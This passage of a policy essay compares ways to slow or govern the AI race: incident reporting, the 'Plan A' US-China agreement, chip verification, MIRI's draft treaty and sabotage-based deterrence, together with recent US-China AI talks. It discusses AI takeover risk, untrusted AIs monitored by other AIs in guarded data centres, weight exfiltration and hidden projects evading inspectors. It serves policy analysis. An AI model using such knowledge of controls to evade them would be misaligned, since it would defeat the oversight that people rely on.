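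The easier reforms also do less by themselves. A report about a dangerous model reduces the danger only if a government, a company or its customers act on it. Suppose a campaign for strict incident reporting has a one-in-five chance of success, and success would raise the chance of a timely slowdown by five percentage points. On average, the campaign would then raise that chance by one point. A direct campaign for a slowdown, with a one-in-200 chance of success, would raise it by half a point. But if officials mostly ignored the reports, and strict reporting raised the chance of a slowdown by only two points, the reporting campaign would add an average of 0.4 points, slightly less than the direct campaign.

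Officials seem unlikely to ignore such disclosures completely, since California based part of its case on OpenAI's own. Faster incident reports and stronger protection for employees therefore look like the better use of effort for someone choosing between the two campaigns in late 2026. Larger penalties would also help, because a company may prefer paying a $1 million fine to filing an embarrassing report.

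## Plans that change all three by international agreement

Voluntary pauses, export controls and reporting rules each mainly affect either takeoff speed, concentration or secrecy, and changing one can make another worse. A few people have therefore proposed changing all three together. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

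### How speed, leads and openness interact

The value of a lead depends on takeoff speed. If AI ability doubles every year, a company three months ahead has systems about 19% better than its nearest rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as good.

A leader that slows down alone uses up its lead. If a company three months ahead halves its speed, it takes six months to do three months of work. That gives it three extra months for safety, but by the end a rival that never slowed down has caught up. If both companies halve their speed, the rival doesn't catch up, and the gap between them grows from three months to six.

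Openness shortens leads because followers can copy what the leader publishes. If publication cuts the lead from three months to one, monthly doubling gives the leader only a twofold advantage. That should reassure anyone who fears that one company or country will take control, but it also leaves the leader one month for caution instead of three, while its rivals move faster with its help. Openness is much safer if everyone has also agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

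### What Plan A proposes

Plan A is a recommendation written as a story. Its American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves normally and cheats when it benefits them. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with an agreement, rather than in 2030 without one. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

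The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s leads the American government to conclude that it has lost control of events, but its analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies keep training and selling AI, but only in monitored data centres and below a limit on ability that both countries raise together. Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

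Companies must also publish their research, though not their model weights. The body that runs the agreement decides which new methods are too dangerous to use. Most progress then comes from adding computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than ideas.

In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Nobody assumes these AIs are trustworthy, so they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Millions or billions of them work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very sure of the results, governments give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the agreement. Until then, the process is meant to be reversible, because each country can shut down or destroy the other's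 data centres.

### Checking that nobody cheats

The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to break it. Verification starts with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel and China's SMIC, can manufacture them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Under Plan A, factories may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors.

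Next, inspectors have to find the chips that companies already own. Most are in data centres that use a whole power station's output, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors should be able to trace most of the others through sales records from Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

That figure is a judgement, and the project's staff had different intuitions about hidden programmes. Alexander treats the missing 1.5% as a share of China's chips, but the project estimates that China, starting a year before the deal, could secretly divert 0.1–1.4% of the *world's* AI compute. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so the upper end would be roughly a seventh of China's total.

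The countries then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each government what the other is doing. One possible method is to keep a secure record of every computation and repeat a random sample on a computer that both sides trust. If 1% of the work were illegal, checking 500 random pieces would give inspectors a 99% chance of finding some of it. This can't reveal work on undeclared chips, so it depends on a successful search for existing chips. The United Nations brief also recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside oversight.

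Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the same project, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. A crash programme that began at the end of 2026 might therefore finish after the most useful moment for an agreement.

### How long a hidden project would need

The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The story assumes the world has the equivalent of about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. A hidden project with 1.5% of the total would have three million, or about one for every 33 in open research.

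The project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, work that would take a year with all the research chips would take about twelve years with one thirty-third of them. This rough check gives much the same answer as the project's own calculation.

One reader could not see why a country only a year away from superintelligence might need another ten years, especially when other developers had to publish their methods. The reply was that a hidden project can copy methods but not computing power, so Plan A holds back better methods and lets computing power grow. The authors also expect new technology, such as reliable lie detectors, to expose hidden projects by 2040, though nobody can count on that yet.

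### Why going too slowly is dangerous

Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose a delay of about ten years instead of fifty mainly because agreements collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had been in force for about two years when the United States left it. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 36% of lasting twenty and 8% of lasting fifty.

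A hidden project also gets closer to success every year. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so an AI that needs a giant data centre today might later need only a university's computers. Inspectors could not then find every dangerous project without powers that Alexander admits would seem authoritarian.

Alexander adds that AI could help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. The longer researchers work on alignment, the smaller the danger from AI is relative to the danger of going without its help. He thinks this argument alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

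### More chips, and a worse race if the deal fails

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a breakdown of Plan A could be far more dangerous than today's race. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would take a year with 2030's compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also immediately use algorithms that had been published but forbidden, and more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

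The plan would put each country's data centres within the other's reach. American data centres would go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada. Their chips would stop working unless the rival country kept sending a coded message. If China saw the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the buildings.

Davidson doubts this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and so might destroying the data centres, while the whole explosion could take hours. He is most worried that nobody would order the attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Here, fear of retaliation would protect the cheat, because a country that enforced the agreement would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, that country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would by then make up most of the physical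 economy.

China would have another reason to hesitate. In the story's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Both also keep chips in storage, and the United States has ten times as many. Destroying the data centres would therefore leave China much further behind.

If the deal fails and nobody destroys anything, China benefits, because by then it has nearly caught up on compute and has read all the published algorithms. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises that risk. Someone who expects catastrophe by default loses little from a faster explosion later, but for someone who thinks compute bottlenecks would prevent an explosion anyway, the extra chips could create a new danger.

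He would rather freeze chip production first and let software improve slowly. A government that regrets the freeze can build more data centres later, but will find it very hard to tear down any it has already built. But software, unlike chips, can leak to hidden projects, and a huge model with readable reasoning may be safer to run than a small, efficient one without it. One contributor to Plan A also prefers to limit compute, and guesses that this could gain 15–30 years in many scenarios. Kokotajlo's team counts that version among about five serious competitors to its own plan.

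Freezing compute first seems better while nobody knows how reliable the monitoring will be. The case for more chips is stronger if inspectors can show that they would notice cheating within hours.

### A stricter treaty and a threat of sabotage

Researchers at MIRI drafted a stricter agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would have no set end date and would last until development could continue safely.

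These limits are very low. By common estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times 10²⁴ operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, and MacAskill's international project would require permission only above 10²⁷. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about a month, while sixteen would take five years. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small collections of chips, though not every chip.

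In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead. They argue that if one state aggressively tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by secretly spoiling training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the leading powers are already in this position. They would combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen each country's economy and armed forces.

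| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | A shared ceiling that rises in steps | A halt with no fixed end | States hold back for fear of attack |
| Concentration | Several companies continue, and China nearly catches up | Nobody may build superintelligence | Rivals stop anyone from pulling far ahead |
| Secrecy | Companies publish methods but protect weights | Inspectors watch chips, and dangerous research is illegal | States rely on spying |
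| If it fails | A race with far more chips | A race with whatever chips remain | Possibly a war |

The threat of sabotage is partly believable. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American supply chain for AI is highly exposed to spying and to attacks that could disable it, and many data centres contain important parts made in China. But a state would also have to know that a rival had crossed the line. An ordinary training run and a bid for dominance may look alike from outside, and software could improve quickly without any new construction visible by satellite. If the chance of an attack based on a false alarm were 2% each year, the chance of at least one over ten years would be 18%.

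The main advantage of deterrence is that it doesn't require a signed agreement. It is better suited to preventing one country from winning than to making AI safe, since several countries could stay below the threshold that would provoke an attack and still build systems that none of them can control. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

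### If somebody finds a cheaper algorithm

All limits on chips are vulnerable to a discovery that makes chips less important. In the discussion of Plan A's launch, one commenter thought researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted the law to restrict who may learn about advanced methods, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons. He thought Plan A's rule that companies must publish was almost exactly wrong.

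Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers, though he was open to them if they had political support and someone could limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Each would then have to fear the technology enough to hold back even when the other might not, which is much harder than keeping an agreement that both can check.

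The earlier arithmetic supports the commenter's worry. A method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same work would shorten a twelve-year hidden project to a little over two years. One reply was that around 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. If so, most discoveries would help a hidden project much less.

The draft treaty addresses this danger more directly by banning the research. At the threefold annual improvement in section six, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations would need a little over six years to match what 10²⁷ operations can achieve today. If improvement at small scale is only 1.5-fold a year, it would take about seventeen years. A research ban should lengthen both periods, but inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a few people with a new idea. Either agreement would soon fail if someone discovered how to get the same results with far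 less computation, so an agreement that gains ten years is a gamble that nobody will make such a discovery in that time.

### Refusal and abuse

China might refuse because it suspects a trick to keep it behind. Alexander thinks it could agree, since it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive. That argument is weaker if China expects to catch up soon. America also has a reason to refuse, because the leader gives up more in a tie. American officials would have to believe that an uncontrolled race is worse for their country than a tie, and few have said anything like that.

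Other countries matter less as long as the leading chips come from so few places. Plan A would offer them benefits for joining, and the draft treaty would start with a coalition. Both would need the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

Part of the objection that governments would abuse their powers is a fear of mass surveillance, which Alexander answers in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. He compares this to ordinary food regulation. The comparison seems fair as long as dangerous AI requires large data centres, because nobody would need to read private citizens' messages.

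Plan A does less to address the fear of concentrated power, because its regulators would have far more power than ordinary inspectors. The body that ran it would decide how capable AI may become and which algorithms people may use, and two governments would be able to shut down most of the world's computing power. If both came under leaders who wanted to suppress opposition, the system that prevented a secret intelligence explosion would also prevent anyone else from building AI to resist them. Publication reduces this danger somewhat, because outsiders could see what the regulators allowed.

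### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though only the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

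Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. The channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

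In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance.

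Even this small step conflicts with one proposal in the debate about Plan A. To make the threat against data centres believable, Davidson suggested letting highly reliable AI systems bomb them without human approval after a violation. The two presidents said humans should keep that kind of decision.

Competition continued in the same week. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA reported that he has also declared that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and an agreement like Plan A would very likely count as that.

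The next chance for the two leaders to talk was the G20 summit in Miami in December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on an AI safety pact by the Manchester summit in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report of a Politico story, says he would need American and Chinese approval and will probably begin with private talks.

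None of these reported agreements limits training or lets one country inspect the other's chips. As a next step toward such an agreement, the think tank IFP has suggested that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and prepare ways to verify them. They could do that without first deciding to slow down.

### Whether an unlikely plan is worth the effort

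Working on a plan can be the best use of someone's time even if the plan has a small chance of adoption. The value of the work depends on how much it changes that chance and on what happens if the plan goes ahead. The following figures are illustrative.

A hundred people could spend three years preparing an agreement that, if it held, would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, much less than the gap between the best and worst of Greenblatt's plans. If their work raised the chance of adoption from 2% to 2.5%, it would lower the risk by an average of 0.1 points (0.5% of 20). The same people could instead do technical research with a 30% chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 points, an average of 0.06 points. Working on the agreement would be the better choice, even though the agreement would almost certainly not be adopted.

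Davidson's objection is that an agreement may collapse and raise the risk, because the race resumes with more chips. If half of all such agreements collapse, and each collapse raises the risk by 10 points, the average benefit of adoption falls from 20 points to 5. The campaign is then worth 0.025 points, less than half as much as the research. A more stable agreement could therefore be worth more than a more popular one. The campaign is also worth less than the research if it raises the chance of adoption by only a tenth of a point, even when every agreement holds.

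Nobody can measure a change from 2% to 2.5% in the chance of an agreement, and an enthusiast can justify almost any campaign by assuming a large enough benefit. It is therefore sensible to prefer work that would be useful even without an agreement. Better monitoring equipment could help a national regulator, and a reliable incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But planning how to divide data centres between Mongolia and Canada is useful only if almost everything else in Plan A has already happened.

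Kokotajlo's team accepts that the plan probably won't happen but thinks political support may grow as AI affects more people. Alexander makes a related argument, borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman, that governments in a crisis turn to whichever plan is ready. This is a good reason to write a plan early, and an even better reason to build and test the monitoring equipment now, because a president who wanted an agreement next year could read the plan quickly but would have to wait for the equipment.
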